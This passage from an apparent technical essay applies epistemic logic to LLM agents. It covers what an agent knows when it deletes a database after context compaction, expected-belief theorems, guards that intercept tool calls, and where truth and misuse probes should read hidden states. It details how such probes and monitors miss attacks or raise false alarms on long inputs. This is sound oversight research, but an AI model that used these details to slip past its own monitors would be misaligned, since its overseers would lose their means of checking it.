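By the clause for K, an agent knows the time as soon as a reliable timestamp is in its text, but the model may not use the timestamp. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models fetch information again once it is stale. They wrote conversations about topics that change at different speeds, from share prices to published regulations, and varied the time before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it had. On a scale where guessing scores 50 per cent, the best of 18 models scored just above 55 per cent without timestamps and no more than 65 per cent with them.

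Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, whether or not people thought they should. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they treated the number of turns as a sign of elapsed time. Fewer than 4 per cent of samples of the Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp. These models are now old, and training on such examples improved several small ones considerably.

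In October 2026, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked newer agents how long their own finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. With the original session available, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When they removed timestamps and other time cues, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. They also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, so the missing time cues may not explain the whole increase. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. Without those, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

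The agents found their evidence in the transcript, such as tool-call durations and the times printed in log files. A summary that keeps only conclusions would remove much of this evidence.

In a separate experiment, researchers asked the agents to work for a set time and gave them access to a clock. Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs, Sol in 39 per cent and Fable in 4 per cent. Finishing on time does not show that an agent used the time well. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work and then wait. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) finds that explicit information about time changes how language models negotiate under a deadline.

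### The absent-minded driver

If an agent can be in the same state twice in one run, it is also harder to say what it should do. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar plans his journey home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second.

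Piccione and Rubinstein call this absent-mindedness. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes it from ordinary forgetfulness because an absent-minded agent cannot tell whether it has already made its decision. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) argues that such models suit computer programs well, since we know what a program will remember, while human memory is harder to predict.

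The driver has to follow the same rule at both exits. Always turning off gives him 0, and always driving on gives him 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, so his best plan is to turn off with probability 1/3, which gives him an expected payoff of 4/3. Choosing at random helps him only because he is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that without absent-mindedness, some plan with no random choices does at least as well as any plan with them.

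Now suppose the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first exit. If he can choose a new p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is:

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

His original choice of p = 2/3 maximises this only if α = 1. But under that plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so over many trips 3/5 of his arrivals are at the first exit. With α = 3/5 the best p is 1/3, so he now wants to turn off with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Yet he still wants the same things and has learned nothing unexpected, since he always knew that he would reach an exit.

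The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to turn off with probability 5/9. Evaluated at the bar, that plan has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the original plan's 4/3.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at his current exit. If he expects to follow the original plan at the other exit and α = 3/5, turning off now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* by asking why he should treat a change of mind as a single event when he may soon face identical circumstances.

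In the same debate, Halpern proposed that the driver should reconsider only at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who decides to keep his plan has no grounds for ruling out the second exit. Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, develop the idea for someone who commits to a plan before setting out. They replace the probability of being at each exit with the probability of reaching it, which is 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second. These add up to more than 1 because the driver can reach both on one trip. Halpern and Pass evaluate the plan from the first exit, where it is worth the same as it was in the bar, so it remains the best one. This approach suits a developer who has to choose an agent's rules before it starts work.

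### Belief at the present step

The value α = 3/5 comes from counting arrivals at an exit, and it is open to dispute. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a rule that divides each trip's probability equally among the exits it reaches. One trip in three ends at the first exit and the other two reach both, so this rule gives α = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which rule is right.

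Halpern analyses the same ambiguity in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a person to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. The question is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Over many repetitions, the coin lands heads in half the experiments, but only a third of all wakings follow heads.

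Halpern argues that the cause is the lack of synchrony, not forgetting. In another version of the story, the agent takes no drug but doesn't notice time passing, and waits for one round after heads and two after tails. It has perfect recall, yet 1/2 and 1/3 are both possible answers. Halpern proves that the two ways of counting agree exactly when all the runs that pass through the agent's present state do so equally often. In a synchronous system, each of these runs passes through that state once.

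The storage agent's repeated summary raises the same question. Suppose half of its tasks are short and produce the summary only at step 31, while the other half produce it at both step 31 and step 57. When the agent has this summary, the probability that its task is short is 1/2 if we count tasks and 1/3 if we count model calls. Requiring the agent to assign at least 40 per cent probability to a short task could therefore be right if we count tasks but wrong if we count model calls.

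Halpern's discussion of bets suggests how to choose between counting calls and counting tasks. If Sleeping Beauty wins a dollar each time she guesses correctly, she should guess tails, because she can win twice. If the total payoff for each experiment is fixed, she has no reason to prefer either answer. Similarly, a company that loses money each time its agent makes a mistake should count calls, while one that loses a fixed amount per failed task should count tasks. With a reliable step counter in the text, both methods give 1/2 at step 31 and zero at step 57.

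## What the agent must know when it acts

The company's requirement, deletes(x) → K test(x), mentions knowledge explicitly, but most specifications don't. A company would more naturally write deletes(x) → test(x), which requires the agent to delete only test copies and leaves open how it tells them apart. If the agent's local state determines its actions, an agent that satisfies either requirement at every point of R also satisfies the other. The proof also shows when the agent needs the knowledge.

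### The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle

Moses calls φ a necessary condition for an action if φ is true at every point of R where the agent performs the action. He calls an action conscious if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it. At two points with the same local state, the agent then performs the action at both or at neither. (The term does not imply awareness.) The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle is:

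if φ is a necessary condition for a conscious action, then Kφ is also a necessary condition for it

To prove this, suppose the agent performs the action at (r, t) without knowing φ. By the clause for K, φ is false at some point (r′, t′) where the agent has the same local state. Since the action is conscious, the agent also performs it at (r′, t′), so φ is not a necessary condition for the action.

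Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When it cannot reach the bank's other computers, it turns Alice away even though her balance is large. The specification mentions only her balance, not what the machine knows. But a machine that paid her without knowing her balance would, in some other run, pay a customer who had no money. Similarly, a storage agent whose summary omits B's status has to leave B alone or look up its status, even if B is a test copy.

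The principle also explains what is wrong with a lucky guess. In the run where the guess is right, the deletion satisfies deletes(x) → test(x). But the requirement covers every run in R, and in another run the same text leads the agent to delete a production database. *Fire!* (2021), a paper on distributed protocols, notes that finding such a run is an effective way to prove a protocol incorrect. A tester can do this without waiting for the agent to destroy real data, by finding two possible histories that leave the agent with the same text, one in which B is a test copy and one in which it is in production, and seeing the agent delete B in the first.

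### Why knowledge at step 3 is not enough

The proof compares only present local states and does not assume perfect recall. It also does not need a clock, although *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) states the principle for systems in which every local state includes the time. The principle therefore applies to agents that forget, and it concerns what they know when they act.

The storage agent knew B's status at step 3, but what it does at step 40 depends on the text it has then, which omits that status. If the agent deletes B given this text, it will also delete B in a run where the user said at step 3 that B was in production and the summary dropped that statement. The agent's earlier knowledge cannot prevent this, because it no longer affects the agent's state at step 40.

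*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) defines a kind of belief that counts only when an agent acts. In one example, General Y is too weak to defeat an enemy camped in a valley. She sets traps to delay its retreat, moves on, and leaves a soldier behind to tell General Z about them when he arrives at noon the next day. Half an hour before Z is due, a false message convinces her that he has been captured. Z arrives, attacks and wins with the help of the traps. The two generals never believe in the plan at the same time, but each believes in it when carrying out their own part.

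To express this, Friedenberg and Halpern use a variable that is true whenever an agent is acting as part of the plan, and they require the agent to hold the belief at every such point. The company's requirement has the same form, but it covers one agent and requires knowledge instead of belief. General Y can lose her belief harmlessly after she sets the traps, but the storage agent loses its knowledge before it acts. If an agent makes several deletions, the requirement applies to each one.

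### When the model samples its actions

Language models usually sample their output. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same text may lead to a deletion in one run and a question for the user in another, so the deletion is not a conscious action. Moses notes that his theorem does not cover such protocols as it stands, but that variants of it do.

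The proof adapts easily to facts already settled when the software draws the tokens. Suppose the agent deletes B without knowing that B is a test copy, and let (r′, t′) be a point with the same text at which B is in production. The agent may do something else in r′, but the same text gives a deletion the same probability there, so R should contain another run that agrees with r′ up to t′ and in which the agent then deletes B, a production database.

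The argument fails for facts that depend on the draw. For example, "the agent is deleting B" is a necessary condition for deleting B, but the agent does not know it before the software draws the tokens.

K fails if even one run is faulty, however rare that run is, so a company that can accept a small error rate needs a probabilistic requirement.

### Expected belief

Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, study requirements such as "when the agent deletes B, B is a test copy with probability at least 0.99". They model a system as a finite tree in which every branch has a positive probability. Each path through the tree is a run, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the way. They define the agent's belief in φ in a local state ℓ as:

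β(φ) = P(φ is true when the agent is in ℓ | the agent reaches ℓ)

Since every run has positive probability, an agent has belief 1 in φ exactly when it knows φ. Their main theorem concerns an action α:

P(φ is true when the agent performs α | it performs α) = E[β(φ) when it performs α | it performs α]

The left side is the probability that φ holds when the agent acts. The right side is the agent's expected belief in φ at that time, which is its average belief over all the runs in which it acts, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem has three conditions:

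- Synchrony: the agent can always tell the time, for example from a reliable step counter.
- A proper action: the agent performs α in at least one run, and at most once in any run. An agent that deletes many databases can satisfy this if the analyst treats "its third deletion", for example, as a separate action.
- Independence: in every local state ℓ, P(φ and α | ℓ) = P(φ | ℓ) · P(α | ℓ).

For the proof, sort the runs in which the agent performs α by its local state at the time. By the law of total probability:

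P(φ when α | α) = Σ P(α happens in ℓ | α) · P(φ | α happens in ℓ)

where the sum is over all local states ℓ in which the agent ever performs α. By independence, the last factor is the same as the probability of φ in ℓ whether or not the agent acts, which is its belief there. The sum is therefore the expected belief.

An analyst must supply probabilities to use the theorem, but some choices, such as what an attacker will do, have none. Zamir and Moses fix each such choice in advance and analyse the resulting trees separately.

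### Acting despite certain failure

Zamir and Moses illustrate the theorem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who are supposed to fire at the same time. Each message between them gets lost with probability 0.1. If Alice's initial state is "go", she sends Bob two messages in the first round. If Bob receives at least one of them, he replies "Yes" in the second round and fires in the third. Otherwise he replies "No" and does not fire. Alice fires in the third round whatever she hears. When Alice fires, Bob must also fire with probability at least 0.95.

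Bob misses both messages with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so he fires with probability 0.99 and the agents meet the requirement. When Alice fires, she can be in three different states:

| What Alice has heard | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

Alice's expected belief that Bob will fire is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is also the probability that he fires. Her belief reaches the required 0.95 with probability 0.991, but with probability 0.009 she fires although she is certain that Bob will not.

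The example also shows how to improve an agent. If Alice did not fire after receiving a "No", she would fire in 99.1% of cases instead of all of them, and Bob would fire with her in 0.99/0.991, or about 99.9%, of those cases.

Her belief reaches the threshold nearly every time, but Zamir and Moses construct systems in which an agent meets the requirement even though its belief almost never reaches the threshold. If the requirement is 0.95, for example, the agent could act with belief 0.9495 in 99 per cent of cases and with belief 1 in the remaining 1 per cent. Its average belief would then be just over 0.95, which meets the requirement.

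We can say more if we ask for slightly less belief. For any ε between 0 and 1:

if P(φ when α | α) ≥ 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent's belief in φ when it performs α is at least 1 − ε

Let the agent's doubt be 1 − β(φ). By the theorem, its average doubt when it acts is at most ε². If its doubt were greater than ε in more than a fraction ε of those cases, the average would be greater than ε², so its doubt is at most ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of them. With ε = 0.1, an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time when it acts must have a belief in φ of at least 0.9 in at least 90 per cent of those cases. Zamir and Moses say that such an agent probably approximately knows φ.

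### Deletions after compaction

Suppose the storage agent deletes one database in each task. In half of the tasks, the software has compacted the context before the deletion, and the remaining text leaves the agent with a belief of 0.8 that the database is a test copy. In the other half, the user's message is still in the context and the belief is 1. If the conditions of the theorem hold, the probability that a deletion hits a test copy is:

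0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

One deletion in ten therefore destroys a production database, always after compaction. The agent would meet a requirement of 90 per cent, although it does not know what it is deleting in half of its tasks. To reach 99 per cent, its belief after compaction would have to rise from 0.8 to 0.98, which could happen if it looked up the status first.

The theorem also shows how summaries that are reliable but imperfect can be useful. When the earlier summariser labels a database "test copy", it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, so the agent is about 99.9 per cent confident that the database is a test copy. If the agent deletes every database with this label, about one deletion in a thousand will be a mistake.

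### Is a sampled tool call independent of the facts?

Zamir and Moses prove that independence holds if the local state determines the action. It also holds if φ depends only on what has happened up to the moment of acting and the agent's protocol assigns probabilities to its actions from the local state alone. A sampled tool call usually meets both parts of the second condition, because whether B is a test copy is settled before the software draws the first token, and the model computes the probabilities from the text. Given the same text, the model is just as likely to delete B if B is in production as if B is a test copy. This can fail in three ways.

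In one case, φ concerns the future. Suppose a backup is running, and φ is the statement that the backup will finish. Given its text, the agent deletes the volume with probability 1/2. If it does, the backup fails; otherwise, it finishes. Before the action is drawn, the agent's belief in φ is 1/2, but whenever it deletes the volume, φ is false. Zamir and Moses make the same point with the fact "the agent does not perform α".

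Independence also fails if the model uses information that the analyst has left out of the local state, such as the encrypted item that OpenAI's compaction returns. Suppose B is a test copy in 80 per cent of the runs with a certain readable text, and the encrypted item records whether B is a test copy or a production database. If the model always deletes test copies but deletes a production database only one time in four, the probability that B is a test copy when the model deletes it is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25), or about 0.94. The belief computed from the readable text is 0.8. Including the encrypted item in the local state makes the two agree.

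The third failure comes from a guard that blocks some calls. Suppose the agent requests each deletion with belief 0.8 that the database is a test copy, and the guard looks up the database and blocks the request if the database is in production. Then every executed deletion hits a test copy, although the agent's belief was 0.8. The theorem still holds for the requests, which depend only on the text and the draw, but not for the executed deletions, which also depend on the database's status. For the same reason, a guarded deletion is not a conscious action of the model, so the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle does not imply that the model knew the database was a test copy. If the analyst treats the model and guard as one agent, with the lookup result in its local state, that agent does know the database is a test copy when it deletes it.

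### Belief is not a probe score

In these calculations, the agent's belief in φ is the probability-weighted share of the runs reaching its current local state in which φ is true. This is a property of the system and does not depend on whether the model represents φ internally. A probe's score is the output of a classifier, which is a different quantity from this belief.

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, train probes to detect incorrect tool calls from the hidden state at the last token of the call. The errors include arguments with the right type but the wrong value, which ordinary software checks can miss. For most of the models they analysed, a randomly chosen incorrect call scored higher than a randomly chosen correct one more than 80 per cent of the time. This measures how well the scores rank the calls. Squaring every score would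 give the same ranking, so a good ranking does not show that calls scored 0.9 are wrong 90 per cent of the time.

Researchers can calibrate a probe so that its scores match observed frequencies, but a score still need not equal the belief in a particular local state. Suppose a calibrated probe for "B is a test copy" gives 0.8 to two equally common texts. The belief could be 1 for one text and 0.6 for the other, since calibration only requires an average of 0.8. A company that relied on the score would treat both texts alike, although the agent knows B's status only in the first.

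### Three moments in a tool call

So far, we have treated a deletion as a single event, but the model writes the call one token at a time. Suppose the model writes delete_database(name="B") at step 40 but could have named another database, C, instead. The agent knows that B is a test copy and C is in production. The table shows what it knows at three moments.

| Moment | What is still open | Knows that B is a test copy | Knows that the database it will name, or has named, is a test copy |
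|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token of the call | whether to call a tool, which tool, which database | yes | no |
| Before the token that settles the name | which database | yes | no |
| After the last token, before execution | only what the software does with the call | yes | yes |

The third column does not change, because the tokens of the call, like the model's written reasoning, add no information about facts that are already settled. If the agent does not know B's status before the call, it will not learn it by writing the call, and its degree of belief about that status will not change.

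The last column changes because it depends on the draw. If the model writes B with probability 0.95 and C with probability 0.05, then just before writing the name, it believes with probability 0.95 that it will name a test copy. But whenever it writes B, it has named a test copy. The fact and the action are not independent, so the expected-belief theorem does not apply. The theorem does apply if the requirement refers to a particular database, as in "when the agent writes delete(B), B is a test copy". This is one reason to write the company's rule with a variable x and check it for each database.

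### Deciding to call a tool

In some models, the choice between calling a tool and replying directly shows in the first token. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied this choice in Qwen3-8B without written reasoning. They used pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. For example, a request to "write" a function led to a tool call, and a request to "discuss" it led to an ordinary reply. They then copied the layer 24 hidden state at the last position of the prompt from the first kind of request to the second. The model switched to a tool call in every held-out case.

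Gong and colleagues also averaged the difference between the two kinds of hidden state and tested it in much longer conversations with 16 to 43 available tools. Adding this average produced a tool call on 70 per cent of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it suppressed 37 per cent of the tool calls. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect in either direction.

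Models that reason in writing may lean towards a tool call even earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two such models to predict whether they would call a tool. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes ranked a case with a call above a case without one more than 90 per cent of the time.

Both studies find information about the model's next action, not about whether that action is justified. A model can be just as likely to call the deletion tool whether or not B is in production. The choice to call a tool also does not determine which database the agent will delete. The moment before the first token therefore suits rules that do not depend on what the tool acts on, such as "call a tool only if you know that the user has asked for one".

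### Choosing the object

For a rule about deciding to delete B, the right time to measure what the agent knows is just before the token that settles the name. The model bases its choice on the text at that point, and the choice is still open. A later measurement would use text that already contains the name, so it might reflect the choice instead of the grounds for it.

The token that determines the name depends on the alternatives. If the databases are called test-orders and prod-orders, it is probably the first token of the name, but if they are called orders-1 and orders-2, it comes at the end. If the model has already written "I will delete B" in its reasoning, the name in the call may already be determined. The decisive token can be found by restarting the model many times from each position and counting how often it goes on to delete B. *Forking Fast* (2026) uses such resampling to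 study how a model's final answer depends on the text so far. The distribution of answers stays nearly constant over long stretches and changes sharply at a few forking points, sometimes after a single token.

The name alone may also not be enough to identify the object. A command to delete notes.txt deletes a different file in each folder, so an earlier command that changed the folder partly determines which file the agent deletes. An older use of the term "knowledge precondition" covers this problem. *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* requires that agents know how to perform an action and can identify its parameters, such as the object it affects. To delete a test copy of a database, for example, an agent must know which of its databases is the test copy, not just that exactly one of them is.

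### Before the software runs the call

A rule about executing a deletion should apply after the last token of the call and as close as possible to the execution. The call is then complete, but the software can still stop it. If the software runs every completed call as written, the text of the call determines the execution at that point, even though the model sampled every token. The execution is therefore a conscious action in Moses's sense, and his principle applies without the changes that sampling requires.

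The software can also check the facts at this point. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that intercepts the finished calls of coding agents, works out what each call presupposes, and compares this with the current files. Before an agent runs the script reproduce.py, for example, the program checks that the file exists. In a test on 2,508 calls, 94 per cent of its warnings were correct, and it found 72 per cent of the calls with false presuppositions. Half of the checks took no more than 1.5 milliseconds. When the program skipped the comparison and treated every presupposition as false, only 58 per cent of its warnings were correct.

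Like any guard of this kind, the program tests whether φ is true, not whether the agent knows it (Kφ). A warning can still give the agent the missing knowledge, because the program adds the warning to the text the agent reads. In a controlled test, agents corrected 95 per cent of the faulty calls after a warning. If the program cannot determine whether a presupposition holds, it lets the call through, so a call that triggers no warning may still have a false presupposition.

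Even a check on the finished call may come too early, because other software can alter the call before it reaches the program that carries it out. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) took shell commands that developers' agents had issued on Windows, replayed them without executing them, and recorded what each piece of software received. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12 per cent of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When it changed the backslashes in a command, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 81 per cent of cases.

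If a deletion command changes in this way, the agent may know that the database it named is a test copy, while the program deletes something else. A rule about execution must therefore refer to the command the program receives.

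## Which token a probe should read

A requirement that names a moment determines what text the agent has at that moment, but not which token a probe should read. By step 40, the storage agent's context may hold 100,000 tokens, and a probe's score for the same fact can change from one token to the next.

### Why the last token became the usual choice

Most truth probes read the last token of a statement. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*: only the last position can attend to the whole statement. The probe's score is w·h_n + b, where h_n is the hidden state at the last of the statement's n tokens.

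The method works well on simple statements. Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for true and false statements about animals. On statements the probes had not been trained on, every type reached an AUROC of 1.0. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had found something the model acquired in training.

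The last hidden state may not contain a usable verdict on a statement, even though the model has access to the whole statement by then. Suppose the model works out that "Boston is in the US." is true when it reaches "US". A last-token probe needs that result to be present at the full stop, but the model need not copy it there, because later positions can attend to "US" directly. The injectivity theorem does not guarantee that the probe will work, because information that survives in the hidden state may be in a form the probe cannot read.

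### Before the deciding word

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to last-token reading for this reason. They also point out that most of a statement has no truth value. For example, "The city of Riga is in" is neither true nor false until the next word, "Latvia", completes it. A probe that detects truth should not classify the statement as true or false before that word.

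They tested a common type of probe, which uses the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements at the last token. When they applied it to every token of several example texts in Llama-3-8B, it gave confident scores to words such as "the", "city" and "of". In one example, it correctly rated a false statement as false at the full stop, scoring it 0.39 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The text continued after that statement, and the score was 0.95 at the question mark that ended the text.

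These examples come from one layer of one model, and the probe was not trained on words in the middle of a sentence. A confident score at "of" shows that the probe responds to something other than truth at that position. It is weaker evidence about how the probe behaves at the full stop, where it was trained. The result at the question mark is a more practical warning, because a monitor that always reads the last token of a message will often read one that comes after the claim.

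### Learning which tokens matter

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe that learns from whole statements. It uses multiple-instance learning, in which a label belongs to a group of examples, called a bag, and not to each example in it. Here a bag contains the hidden states of all the tokens in one statement. To train a detector for true statements, they treat each true statement as a positive bag, in which at least one token should carry the signal. All other statements are negative bags, in which no token should. Training has three stages:

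1. Fit a first direction w and offset b. Every token in a negative bag should satisfy w·h + b ≤ −1. In a positive bag of L tokens, only the average score has to meet a condition: it should be at least (2 − L)/L. This is the average when one token scores +1 and the others score −1. For a statement of eight tokens, it is −0.75. The fit allows violations at a cost.
2. Score every token in the positive bags. Label a token positive if its score is among the highest, for a chosen fraction of all these tokens, and if it belongs to the part of the statement that decides its truth. Label all the others negative.
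3. Discard the bags and train an ordinary linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), on the individual tokens with their new labels.

The probe uses three detectors trained in the same way, one each for true statements, false statements, and statements the model cannot classify as either. A final step turns their scores into probabilities. The probe abstains when the evidence, judged against a set of calibration statements, does not single out one label.

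The statements for the "neither" class are about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled these as true or false. A probe for the storage agent also needs a "neither" class, because after a bad summary the text supports neither "B is a test copy" nor "B is in production".

The study covered 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets, on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the new probe averaged between 0.79 and 0.96 on the subject it was trained on, and between 0.62 and 0.90 on the other subjects. It outperformed a three-class SVM trained on last tokens in 46 of the 48 model-dataset combinations.

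That result is weaker evidence about position than it seems, because both probes scored every token of a statement, although the SVM had been trained only on last tokens. When the SVM read only the last token, it did about as well as the new probe, though it generalized less well to other subjects. So the last token did contain the signal, and the SVM did poorly because it was scoring positions it had never seen in training. The new probe also doesn't fire before the deciding word, partly because stage 2 of its training labels every earlier token negative.

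### Last token, maximum and average

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading positions directly. They gave three models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each followed by a true or false answer. They also used restaurant and shop reviews labeled positive or negative. They scored each text in three ways: from its last token, from its highest-scoring token (maximum pooling), and from the average of its tokens' hidden states (mean pooling). For the questions, they pooled only over the answer.

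| Property | Model | AUROC at the last token | Change with the maximum | Change with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truth | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truth | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

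The maximum was worse in all six cases. The mean was slightly worse for truth, and the difference was clear in LLaMA and Gemma. For sentiment, the mean made no reliable difference, and Sadeghi and Becker suggest that this is because sentiment is spread over a whole review.

However, the maximum used a direction fitted at the last token. Their probes have the form:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of true and false texts, Σ describes how much the hidden states vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the probe corrects for that variation. The correction matters a great deal. With a well-chosen λ the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, but with the plain difference μ₁ − μ₀ it was only 0.60 to 0.89. At another position the averages and the variation are different, so the best w is different too. Sadeghi and Becker did not fit a direction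 to all positions. They conclude only that a direction from the last token does not transfer to the others. (For the mean, they did refit the direction to the averaged states, so this caveat does not apply there.)

The two studies' results therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, probes trained on last tokens did well at last tokens and worse elsewhere. Neither study compared otherwise identical probes trained at the deciding word and at the last token, which would show directly whether the signal fades between those positions. Until someone makes that comparison, it is safest to read a probe at the kind of position where it was trained.

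### Long inputs

An agent's context is far longer than a test statement, and pooling over it raises different problems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can appear anywhere in a prompt, including between code files that fill most of a million tokens. They trained the probes on short prompts because training on long ones as well cost 22 times as much.

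Let v_j be the probe's score at token j, and let a_j = exp(q·y_j) be the weight it gives that token, where y_j is the token's hidden state after passing through a small neural network and q is a learned vector. Most of these probes add up several such scores, each with its own learned vectors, but the table leaves this out. The table shows the share of attacks missed in long prompts and the share of harmless long prompts that raised an alarm.

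| Reading | Score | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (a linear probe) | (1/n) Σ v_j | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (softmax attention) | Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum (MultiMax) | max_j v_j | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest rolling mean | max over t of Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, for the ten tokens ending at t | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A weighted average fails on long inputs because the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose one token reveals an attack and has a score of 10 and, before normalization, a weight of e⁸, or about 2,981. Every other token has a score of −1 and a weight of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the revealing token gets 75 per cent of the total weight, and the prompt scores about 7.2. In a prompt of a million tokens, it gets 0.3 per cent, and the prompt scores about −0.97. Kramár and colleagues say that softmax weighting raises too many alarms on long contexts,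 but in their main results it raised none on harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks.

Taking the maximum removes this dilution, since the revealing token still scores 10 however much text surrounds it. But each additional token could also score high by chance. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.1 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 59 per cent for 900,000. A version of MultiMax that added up 20 maxima missed no attacks but raised an alarm on 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

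A rolling mean is a compromise between averaging scores over the whole prompt and taking the single highest score. It averages each token's score with those of only nine neighbours, so the rest of a long prompt cannot dilute a revealing token, and lower scores nearby often offset a stray high one. Training a softmax probe on long prompts worked slightly better, with 1.3 per cent of attacks missed and 1.2 per cent false alarms, but it is more expensive.

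### "Anywhere in the text" is not "known now"

Taking the maximum probe score across tokens suits attack detection, because a harmful request matters wherever it appears, but it does not suit a requirement about what an agent knows when it acts. Suppose the user says at step 5 that database C is a test copy and at step 20 that C has gone into production, both correctly at the time. At step 40 the agent should not delete C. The hidden states from step 5 depend only on the text up to step 5, so if the probe scored "C is a test copy" highly there, the maximum is still high at step 40.

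If s_t is the score at token t, the maximum so far is:

M_t = max(s₁, …, s_t) = max(M_{t−1}, s_t)

As long as the software only appends text, M_t can never fall. It exceeds a threshold if and only if the score has exceeded that threshold at some position so far, even if the score has since dropped. The highest rolling mean can't fall either. An average can fall, but it mixes scores from before and after the correction.

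To find out what the text supports now, a probe has to read a token that comes after all the relevant evidence. But the last token in an agent's context is rarely the end of a statement about C. It may be a closing bracket in a list of 50 databases, where it is unclear which database a truth score would be about.

Some properties can be probed without a statement. Sadeghi and Becker also read the last token of a question, before the model had written an answer, to predict whether any of six answers would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95. The model declined to answer most of the questions that had no correct answer among the six, so the probe may largely have predicted whether the model would decline. Such a reading concerns the question as a whole, so a probe for the status of one database among many needs some way to specify which one.

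### What hidden states add to the visible text

A program that reads an agent's transcript is an obvious alternative to a probe. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compares the two. A probe cannot supply information that the text lacks, so an ideal reader of the text could do at least as well as any probe. A probe can still be useful because it takes little compute and real readers of text are far from ideal.

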